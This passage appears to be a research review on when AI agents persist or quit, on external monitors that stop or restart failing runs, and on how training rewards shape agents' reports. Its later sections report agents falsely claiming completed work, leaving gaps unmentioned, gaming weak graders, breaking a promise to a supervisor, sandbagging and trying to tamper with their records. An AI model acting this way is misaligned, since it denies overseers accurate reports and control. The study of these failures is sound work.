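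All of these decisions were short and hypothetical, so they don't rule out a sunk-cost effect in an agent with hours of its own work in its context. To test for one, researchers could give copies of an agent the same half-finished project and tell some that it had taken ten minutes and others that it had taken ten hours. Any difference in willingness to continue would then come from the reported time. The agents would have to inspect the project before deciding, since they might otherwise take the longer time as a sign that the project is difficult.

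### Other reasons for persistence

Inflated estimates are probably a common reason agents keep to a failing approach, because agents overestimate their chances in nearly every study where they are asked to estimate them, and the opening example shows that an overestimate is enough to keep an agent going. Inflated estimates are a weaker explanation for why an agent repeats the exact same command. After one command fails, an agent may reasonably think that its plan has a 60% chance of working, but it has little reason to expect the same command to work on the fourth try unless the tool fails at random.

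*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence, but it uses the word in an unusual sense. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next actions, and finds that the spread is very narrow during loops. This measure doesn't show whether the model expects the action to succeed. A model could be 99% likely to click a button again and, if asked, give the click a 5% chance of working.

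A narrow spread would also fit *imitation*. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a context containing the same command five times may make a sixth more likely. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, propose a similar cause, which they call "in-context locking". They had agents discover hidden rules in three simulated environments and sorted the failures into eight categories:

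- repetitive looping
- settling too early on one hypothesis
- incoherent planning
- misuse of tools
- memory problems
- experiments that change several things at once
- errors that the agent keeps repeating
- a wrong picture of how the environment works

The researchers attribute looping entirely to locking, and three other failure categories partly to it. But they built these causes into the definitions of the categories, so counting the failures can't test whether those causes are right. They also found that the model GLM-4.5 became more certain of its next words as runs went on, which they see as a sign of locking. An agent that was learning how its environment worked could show the same trend.

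Changing what the agent can see in its context is a better test. Xu and colleagues limited how much of its history Gemini could see in the software-package environment. It succeeded in 66% of runs with a limit of 200 turns, 70% with 150, 77% with 100 and 71% with 50. These runs end after 120 steps, so the limits of 150 and 200 should both have included the full history. If they did, chance alone can produce a difference of four points, and the gain from a shorter history is less certain than it looks. In *TIDE*, seven of 17 models scored better at FrozenLake with no history, but only one by a wide margin.

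These experiments also can't separate imitation from the difficulty of finding useful facts in a long record. Researchers could separate the two using *MIRAGE-Bench*'s frozen runs, by replacing the repeated actions with one line saying that the agent had tried the action five times without success. The line contains the same information, so if a model then tries something else, the repeated text was holding it back.

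Some agents may persist because they have no other plan. Gemini succeeded every time when it knew the rules for the lights, which shows that it could carry out a solution but often couldn't discover one. In web research, the obvious alternative is to try a different search, and Li and colleagues' agents often changed their line of search.

Making an agent's actions more varied is not enough to improve its results. When Seah and colleagues raised the randomness of Model E's output, the number of different tool messages rose by 142%, but its scores fell by 39%. Greater randomness also makes each action less reliable, so this doesn't show that variety itself is harmful. An agent told to "try something different" might do better if it first had to name two explanations for the failure and a test that would distinguish between them.

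Agents can also record feedback accurately but treat evidence against their hypothesis as confirmation. In one of Luo and colleagues' environments, DeepSeek-V3 had to work out how an alien species inherits its traits. It crossed blue and white organisms for dozens of steps and wrote almost the same notes each time. It kept concluding that the colours either blended or appeared together in one organism, although the offspring it recorded were blue or white. Blue was in fact completely dominant over white.

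*MIRAGE-Bench* separately tests cases where the environment has explicitly reported an earlier action as an error. Models clearly failed to take the error into account in 19% to 40% of these cases. More feedback would not have helped, because the agent already had the message it needed. In the lights environment, by contrast, a failed action produces only a generic message, so the agent has to design its own experiments to learn why the action failed.

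### Giving up too soon

An agent that underestimates its chances can stop when it should continue. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the average estimate for Claude three quarters of the way through was 17%, but 27% of its attempts succeeded. If success is worth $10 and finishing costs $2, an agent that believed the 17% estimate would expect to lose $0.30 by continuing, so it would quit. At the actual success rate of 27%, continuing would gain $0.70 on average.

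Model F's habit of giving up is harder to judge. In one run, it kept submitting the same wrong answer, then quit on the grounds that the puzzle might be "too difficult for me to solve". It kept to one answer too long and then may have abandoned the task too soon. Seah and colleagues observe that repetition often seems to lead Model F to give up.

Some agents may have given up because of problems in the test environment. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 40% of Model F's failed runs on the easier puzzles and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle required an internet file that the agents could not download, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues think the affected puzzles can be solved in other ways, but an agent that can't find another way may be right to stop.

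Model E gained little from persisting, as doubling its token limit (the amount of text it could process in a run) from 2.5 million to 5 million led to almost no additional successes. Because of this, and because the two models differ in skill, Model E's higher success rate doesn't show that Model F would have done better by carrying on.

Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring how much stopping early lowers scores. They ran the same models both with a fixed number of experiments and with the option to stop at any time. On their scoring scale, people averaged 26.5 and the best model 14.3.

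| Model and environment | Tool calls, fixed length | Tool calls, free to stop | Change in score when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, letter sequences | 99 | 25 | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, genetics | 69 | 33 | about +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grid | 79 | 72 | about +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, genetics | 71 | 12 | slightly higher |

Qwen seems to have stopped too soon. Luo and colleagues attribute Gemini's improvement to the fixed length having been too short, but Gemini made fewer tool calls when it could choose how many to make. DeepSeek cut its calls by more than four fifths and did no worse. Stopping after 12 calls was sensible for DeepSeek given how it had been using its extra experiments, though a better investigator would have continued.

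A short run is not enough to show that an agent gave up too soon. To find out, researchers would have to copy the run at the point where the agent quit, then make some copies continue and others start over. If success is worth $10 and continuing or starting over costs $3, quitting was a mistake only if at least one of those options succeeds more than 30% of the time.

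## Stopping or restarting a run from outside

An agent's own confidence estimates are a weak basis for stopping a run, especially in web research, where they were poor until the last step. An operator can instead train a separate model on finished runs and use it to predict from the record so far whether a new run will fail.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor of this kind for coding agents.

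1. **Label finished runs.** The researchers cut each run into short windows. Every window from a failed run gets the label "abort". Windows from a successful run get "continue", or "deliver" if they come from its last two steps.
2. **Train small models.** Five copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model learn to predict the label from the step number, the last three actions and their results. The failure score is the average probability they give to "abort".
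3. **Set a threshold.** The researchers found the highest score that each of 90 successful runs reached, then set the threshold so that at most 5% of those runs would have crossed it.
4. **Watch new runs.** The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and ends it as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

The labels are crude, because good steps in a run that later fails are also marked "abort".

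### Cheaper successes, but fewer of them

Liang and colleagues measure the benefit by the *cost per retained solve*:

(cost of running the agent + cost of the monitor's checks) / number of successful runs that the monitor let finish

They replayed finished runs, so they knew how each run that the monitor ended would have turned out.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per retained solve |
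|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% (303 of 306) | 5.0% (6 of 119) | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% (326 of 326) | 0% (0 of 99) | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% (104 of 144) | 43.5% (30 of 69) | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% (98 of 107) | 19.8% (21 of 106) | −30.6% |

With Luna on Pro, the monitor ended 70 runs, 40 of which would have succeeded. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much a success is worth. On Verified, Luna's 425 runs cost $28.44 in total, or about 9 cents per success. The monitor saved about $1.55 there and lost three successes, which is 52 cents saved for each success lost. An operator with a long queue of equally useful tasks gains, because 52 cents can pay for several other successes, but an operator who needs these particular bugs fixed loses unless a fix is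 worth less than 52 cents.

The threshold also transferred badly. It should have stopped about 5% of successful runs, but with Luna it stopped 1.0% on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. The monitor ranked runs about equally well on both benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.61. Luna's successful runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps versus 13, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Successful runs on Pro may also have received worse scores from the monitor.

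Evidence that misleads agents about their own work can also mislead an outside monitor. Two of Luna's runs on Verified illustrate the monitor's errors. In one, the agent was struggling with an unresponsive terminal and the score reached 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, but the finished patch passed. In the other, the agent's own tests passed, it was ready to finish, and the score never exceeded 0.55, but the patch failed.

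Better predictions don't guarantee savings. Let *g* be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and *r* the share of successes lost. The cost per retained solve, relative to letting every run finish, is then

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*).

Claude Opus 5, judging Sonnet's runs on Verified, had the best AUROC in the study, at 0.75. It avoided 16.0% of running costs and lost 4.3% of successes, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs. Total cost was therefore 1.289 times the original, with 0.957 times as many successes, so each success cost 35% more. If the checks had been free, each success would have cost 12% less. Each check cost about 8 cents, more than 300 times as much as one by StopLoss. On Pro, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive and the checks cheaper, the same judge reduced the cost per success by 26.5%.

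### Hard tasks or failing attempts

A monitor can score well just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example in which an agent runs two tasks ten times each and succeeds nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that scores every run with its task's average success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but only 0.50 within each task.

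Among attempts at the same task, early monitors had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only once the monitor's AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing tasks well helped much more. With 2 million tokens, an agent solved 162 tasks when it favoured those with a high chance of success relative to their token use, and 53 when it took tasks in rotation. That policy started from another model's success rates and used each task's average token use, so it would do less well on unfamiliar tasks. Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models, which is discouraging for monitoring the best agents of late 2026.

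StopLoss was tested on one run per task for each agent, so its AUROC may also partly reflect task difficulty. Recognising a hopeless task halfway through still saves money, though less than declining it at the start. But it doesn't justify a restart, because the agent would face the same task again.

With enough evidence, it is possible to tell successful runs of a task from failed ones. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this for complete runs with AUROCs of up to 0.95. Their predictors compared each run with about 33 labelled runs of the same task, which an operator rarely has outside training.

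### What a restarted run should inherit

Restarting discards the work already done. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 147,002 coding runs to compare restarting after 20,000 tokens with carrying on. In one set-up with a 75,000-token limit, 28.7% of runs succeeded when the agent carried on. When a monitor restarted the lowest-scoring half, 20.7% succeeded and the runs used slightly more tokens. A restarted agent had to explore the code again with only 55,000 tokens left. Carrying on gave more successes for fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 configurations tested.

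*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of that work. Its monitor has only 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task and the last eight steps. The researchers trained it on final outcomes and on intermediate progress, which they measured by replaying each run's commands, testing the unfinished patches, and recording how many of the tests the patch needed to fix were passing. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents.

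After an alarm, a new run starts without the old conversation or a summary of it, since a summary might draw the agent back into the same faulty reasoning. The earlier code edits are switched off at first, and the prompt describes them as unverified. The agent can inspect them and apply or discard them.

A test of this on 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B used a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of successful runs. Based on the published percentages, the monitor flagged 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

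| After an alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Overall success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | – |
| Restart from nothing | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Most of the advantage came from doing less damage after false alarms. Some of it came from delaying the stop so that the old run could finish its current edits before the system saved them. When the system stopped runs immediately, restarts lost 18.8% of the falsely flagged successes instead of 8.8%. The 500 runs covered only 100 tasks, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the same extra tokens differently would have helped as much.

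The timing of a restart also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) picked restart points in 30 failed runs by measuring how the chance of success had changed along each run. Fresh runs from those points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 points. The measurements were made after the runs had failed, so a live monitor would choose restart points less well.

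### Reading the model's internal activity

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from the numbers inside the agent's model as it writes each action. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, checks these numbers in each of the first six rounds and can end the run in any of them. The operator chooses what share of the runs that would succeed must pass all six checks, and the software searches for the thresholds that save the most computation within that limit.

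The researchers tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated shop. When the target was to keep 90% of successes, the best results saved 60.2% of generated tokens in the game and 54.9% in the shop, and the weakest saved 24.7%. At a 95% target, the best savings fell to 45.0% and 41.5%. In the shop at that target, probes saved 41.6% of one model's tokens, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used only simple features of the model's behaviour.

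These probes may also be recognising hard tasks, since the main results don't compare attempts at the same task. When *Disentangling Task Difficulty* made that comparison on coding tasks, early probes on two larger models had average AUROCs of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The same internal activity identified the code repository almost perfectly. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to users.

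Ruan and colleagues calculate how many successful runs an operator needs to check that a monitor rarely stops such runs. To be 95% confident that the monitor keeps at least 98% of them, the operator needs at least 149 new successful runs, with none stopped. A monitor that kept only 98% would have about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁴⁹) of keeping all 149. For 99%, the operator needs 299. StopLoss had 90 successful runs for setting its threshold on Luna.

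### Requiring evidence before the agent may finish

Evidence-carrying termination, from Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), prevents an agent from finishing too early, whereas the other monitors end runs that look likely to fail. The operator lists what the answer must contain, and the agent has to cite recorded tool results for each item. Ordinary software then checks that the tool call succeeded, that it covered the right subject and dates, and that the stated value can be recomputed from the results. If any check fails, the agent is told why and must continue.

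In 288 test cases with planted faults, this system never let an agent finish wrongly, while a simpler completion check allowed it in 252. Liu designed the faults to break the rules that the software enforces, so zero errors were to be expected. A second test is more informative, because the agents could respond to a refusal. Starting from unfinished work, they stopped without adequate support in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under the simpler check. They also completed slightly more tasks with proper support (97 of 132, compared with 92). The system used about 4,650 more tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

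A language model that read the whole record made more errors of both kinds. It let 18 of the 66 unfinished runs stop too early and rejected 21 of 66 finished ones.

Liu's tasks were artificial lookups and calculations, whose requirements are easy to list. The system also can't detect a requirement that the operator forgot. In the database migration described at the start, "the index tests pass" would have been true and well supported, but the migration still failed.

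### Runs that never get an outcome

Once a monitor stops a run, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender that sees whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine called *verification bias*, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease.

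Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and a monitor flags 300 of them. If every attempt ran to the end, 90 of the flagged attempts and 560 of the other 700 would succeed, so the agent's competence without the monitor would be 65%.

| What happens to flagged runs | Recorded successes | Recorded attempts | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all, leave them out of the record | 560 | 700 | 80% |
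| Stop all, record them as failures | 560 | 1,000 | 56% |
| Let a random tenth finish, count each ten times | 560 + 90 | 1,000 | 65% |

In the last row, 30 flagged runs finish and about nine succeed. Each finished run represents ten flagged runs, so the estimate is about 90 successes in 300. The estimate is unbiased, but with so few finished runs it could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction. The operator gives up about a tenth of the savings.

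The finished runs also show that 30% of the alarms were false. If the monitor stopped every flagged run, its record would contain no false alarms, and retraining it with those runs marked as failures would make it more confident in its mistakes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail because they can't recover outcomes that nobody observed. According to *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), every type of case should have some chance of going ahead. The payments company Stripe faces the same problem when it blocks payments that look fraudulent, and Michael Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, recommends adding some randomness to such decisions.

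Some systems predict the outcome of a run they stop. *EarlyEval* (2026) halts benchmark runs early and records the predicted outcome. Gill and colleagues stopped training runs when their predictor was confident of success or failure and used the prediction as the reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3% without a clear loss in performance. But a prediction based mainly on task difficulty adds no information about whether the agent's approach was sound. If an agent's memory stores such predictions as outcomes, the agent may learn to avoid a kind of task without having failed at it.

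### What the agent still has to judge

An outside monitor can take over some decisions to stop and reject unsupported claims that a task is complete. But it needs finished runs from similar agents on similar tasks to learn from. The StopLoss models were trained only on GPT runs, and they stopped no Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs on Verified, even with an adjusted threshold. A failure score also doesn't show why a run is going wrong, so the agent still has to work out the cause before it decides what to do next.

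An agent can still use an alarm as evidence when estimating its own chance of success. Luna succeeded in 68% of its runs on Pro, and a StopLoss alarm lowers its estimated chance of success to 57%. At 57%, the agent has more reason to run another test than to give up. On Verified, an alarm lowers the estimate from 72% to 33%, but the 33% comes from only nine alarms.

Interrupting an agent with advice can also make it perform worse. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for mistakes during a run and send the agent guidance. The success rate rose by 4.2 percentage points for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B but fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B. They suspect that the advice disrupted reasoning that was already sound. An alarm without advice, with a known error rate, would interfere less, but none of these studies tested whether agents would give it the right weight.

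## Rewards for claiming success and rewards for admitting failure

Training shapes what an agent reports as well as how it works. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a true claim of success earns 1, a false claim costs *k*, and an admission of failure earns 0. If the agent has a chance *p* of having succeeded, a claim of success earns on average

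*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is positive only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), the same threshold as for answering a question when wrong answers carry a penalty. With *k* = 0 the agent should always claim success, and with *k* = 3 it should do so only when *p* is above 75%.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. OpenAI reports that o3 answered 59% of PersonQA's factual questions correctly and 33% incorrectly, while the older o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% incorrectly. If each correct answer earns one point, o3 scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but o1 scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.7 points. Republic World (2025) reports that OpenAI has since proposed that benchmarks penalise confident errors more than admitted uncertainty.

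A penalty helps only as far as the agent can tell its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds 35% of the time and can't tell which attempts succeeded. At *k* = 3 it earns the most reward by always admitting failure, while at *k* = 0.5 it earns the most by always claiming success. In both cases, its reports give no information about which attempts succeeded.

### A grader that cannot see the work

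A grader that reads only the final report will accept some false claims of success. If it accepts a share *f* of them, the agent earns 1 for each false claim accepted and loses *k* for each one rejected. Claiming success then has an expected reward of *p* + (1 − *p*)(*f* − (1 − *f*)*k*), where *p* is the probability that the agent succeeded. The table shows how high *p* must be for claiming success to be worthwhile.

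| Grader | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | always pays | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Accepts 40% of false claims | always pays | 17% | 58% | 83% |
| Accepts 80% of false claims | always pays | always pays | always pays | 50% |
| Rejects 20% of true claims | always pays | 63% | 94% | never pays |

Raising the penalty makes up for a grader that accepts bad work, but it also increases the harm from a grader that rejects good work. The tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for software issues rejected about half of the correct patches. With those tests as the grader and *k* = 3, the agent would lose 1 point on average for a true claim of success, and it would learn never to make one.

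The grader may also penalize admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report that discloses gaps may get a lower rating than one that claims to be complete. If the grader accepts 40% of false claims and *k* = 3, a penalty of 0.5 for admitting failure lowers the threshold for claiming success from 58% to 38%.

Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to reason in a particular way. The grader sees only the output, so other things being equal it should give the highest rating to an answer in which the model claims to have followed the instructions, whether or not it did. The model has less reason to lie if its answer may be wrong, because the grader would probably penalise an error less if the model had admitted taking a shortcut. In their factorisation example, OpenAI's o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when a comment mentioned that the number was prime.

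### One reward for every step

Many training set-ups give no reward until the attempt ends, as in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026). The basic method, the *policy gradient*, then adjusts the model to raise its average reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) writes this average as

R̄ = Σ π(*y*|*x*) R(*x*, *y*),

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of producing the output *y* from the prompt *x*, and R is the reward for that output. An agent's output may contain hundreds of steps, but they all share one value of R. In the common version that subtracts the average reward for the task, an attempt that earns 1 where the average is 0.4 pushes up the probability of every step with the same weight, 0.6. That includes the correct diagnosis, a needless search and the sentence "I ran the full test suite", even if the agent never ran it.

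Over many attempts, much of this undeserved credit cancels out. A choice becomes more likely only if attempts that include it earn more reward on average than attempts that don't, so a false sentence is reinforced if it sways the grader but not if the grader ignores it. Smyth and colleagues likewise conclude that a single reward doesn't favour overclaiming by itself, but could if incomplete work earns reward when the report makes it look successful.

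Training can reinforce lucky choices in the same way. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it runs the tests and 60% when it skips them. If it makes four attempts of each kind, skipping will produce more successes about a quarter of the time, and training on such a batch will reinforce skipping. Training on more batches corrects the mistake, unless the checker passes so much bad work that skipping earns more reward on average.

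### What experiments have shown

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that a flawed reward teaches models to mislead. Training on human feedback made models more convincing but not correspondingly more correct. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the training no longer rewarded convincing explanations. Since the researchers changed the reward, the comparison supports their conclusion that the flawed reward made the models more persuasive. The study covered only answers and short programs, though, so the result may not hold for agents' reports on hours of work.

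In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

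| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded far more strongly to these beliefs when it had a reason to falsify regulatory reports. To check whether later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, the researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership or EU law, but its choices among those three changed comparatively little. OpenAI separately found that models reasoned more about grading and oversight during capabilities training of this kind.

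These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. They don't show that o3's real graders rewarded broken promises. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one such training run, mostly on short tasks.

### Plausible causes of everyday false claims

A search of o3's conversations found 71 cases in which it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat, which it could not do. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* reported that OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-5's launch that earlier models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task".

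OpenAI's explanation deserves weight because the company knows how it trained o3, but explaining the behavior after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the grader. The software also discarded o3's private reasoning between turns. When a user asked how it had reached a result, o3 may have had no record of its reasoning and written what a human colleague might say.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models pursue the appearance of success. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while another runs. Opus added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code, and Opus described this in its report as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked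 directly whether it had converted the program, Opus said it hadn't.

Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping difficult parts without saying so. Misleading write-ups did fool some of Greenblatt's AI reviewers, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. If training graders are as easy to fool, false claims will earn reward. But this evidence comes mainly from one person's unusually demanding projects, and the link to training is a guess. Training that punished overlong runs could explain some of the unfinished work, since Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context.

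It is also possible that no grader was ever fooled. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the training tasks were easy enough, models would always have done the work they reported. The reward would then not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, so a model could have learned only to make the claim. A more careful grader would not help, because there would be no false claims to penalise. Training would need tasks tedious enough that agents sometimes leave them unfinished.

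### Training on impossible tasks

Developers can train an agent on tasks that no agent can finish, for instance because a file or tool is missing, and reward it for admitting failure. These tasks are easy to grade because every claim of success is false. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI used this method against false claims like o3's. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that the rate of deception in conversations typical of ChatGPT fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning responses. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't credit the drop to this method alone.

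If a supposedly impossible task has a solution, the method punishes the agent for finding it. Even with correct labels, the method can reward giving up on solvable tasks, because an agent may be unable to tell impossible tasks from hard ones. Suppose admitting failure gets a reward of 1 on impossible tasks and 0 on others. After working on a task, an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the task is impossible and a 30% chance that it has solved it. Admitting failure then has an expected reward of 0.4, the same as if the agent had given up at the start, while claiming success has an expected reward of at most 0.3.

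Smyth and colleagues doubt that such a narrow correction can solve the problem. In their file-review benchmark, the three GPT-5.6 models, all released after OpenAI adopted the method, misled the user in 205 of 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%). The rate for the other nine models was 75%, and the kind of misleading report also differed.

| Incomplete reviews | GPT-5.6 models | Other nine models |
|---|---|---|
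| Falsely claimed a complete review | 48% | 55% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 45% | 21% |
| Admitted the gap | 6% | 25% |

A reward that penalises false statements but ignores omissions could produce this pattern. So could many other differences between the companies' training.

The 93.6% rate doesn't show that training on impossible tasks failed. The benchmark included neither o3 nor a version of GPT-5.6 without that training, so we don't know what the rate would have been without it. Every task was also possible, so an agent that had learned to report missing files or tools would have had none to report. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on impossible tasks, and then give both long but possible work. We also can't infer much from the 93.6% about how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found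 severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though that is a share of all sessions and counts only severe cases.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the task.

1. The model answers the user and gets the usual reward for the answer.
2. A system message asks for a report, the *confession*. It lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
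3. Another grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and earns more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Since some of those cases involved no misbehaviour, the model failed to confess in more than 4.4% of the cases where it did misbehave.

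*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results from five tests for hallucination. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, confessed falsely in 11%, and did neither in 42.2%. It therefore failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed after about 21% of its answers without hallucinations. By these figures, a confession multiplies the odds that the model hallucinated by 4.5, and the lack of a confession divides them by about 11.5.

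OpenAI also tried an unreliable grader. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted poorly graded both the letters and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting bad letters, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

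*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could reward a model for cheating and then for admitting it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also trick the confession grader half the time. Admitting the cheating still has the higher expected reward if the confession grader accepts true admissions more than half the time, which is likely because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did so.

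A grader that accepts too many false admissions of failure creates the opposite problem. Suppose it accepts 90% of true reports of either kind, 70% of false confessions and 20% of false denials. The model then gets more reward on average by confessing whenever it estimates more than a 22% chance that it failed. Such a grader might lead to false confessions like those in the hallucination tests, though uncertainty alone could also cause them.

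Confessions are a better remedy for overclaims than for overconfidence, because a model can confess only what it knows it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all the cases confessions missed came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an unnoticed mistake. An agent that opened one file and reported reading 240 can confess that, but the agent that believed its database migration worked would report success again.

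Confessions can also be incomplete. On a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues found that the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a score that would have blocked its release. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training might make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, because it changes the weights the model uses for them. The paper's method instead puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works.

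### Comparing the report with the record

Smyth and colleagues distinguish the evidence a grader sees from how finely it assigns rewards. A grader that reads the full record can score the whole attempt or each step. The evidence matters most for false claims about actions, because the tool calls show whether the agent opened a file or ran a test.

If a training grader caught 87% of false claims, as the detector built on GPT-6 Astra did in coding reports, the 75% threshold at *k* = 3 would fall only to 71%. A much weaker grader could deter deliberate lies, because at *k* = 3 such a lie loses on average as long as the grader catches more than a quarter of them. None of these studies trained an agent against a grader of this kind, and detection might get worse as the agent learned what the grader missed.

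An agent could also satisfy the grader without doing the work properly. In Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half the lines, so a reward for opening files would encourage skimming. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tried ways of tampering with the records. The software around the agent therefore has to write the record somewhere the agent can't change it.

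Even with a complete and accurate record of the work, a grader may not be able to tell whether the work is right. To grade the claim "All tasks complete" after the database migration, a grader would have had to test whether the migration restored missing indexes.

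## Training stated confidence against actual outcomes

Developers can ask an agent for its probability of success and score that probability against the actual outcome, rather than rewarding the agent for claiming success or admitting failure. This works only if the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its honest estimate, and some plausible scoring formulas don't meet that condition.

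### A reward that peaks at the true probability

The Brier reward is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, or 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0). If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on *c*, and this penalty is zero when *c* equals *p*. An agent with a 35% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.77 if it states 35%, and 0.63 if it states 73%. A reward with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The simpler reward 1 − |*c* − *Y*| is not proper, because an agent with a 35% chance would get the highest average reward by stating 0%.

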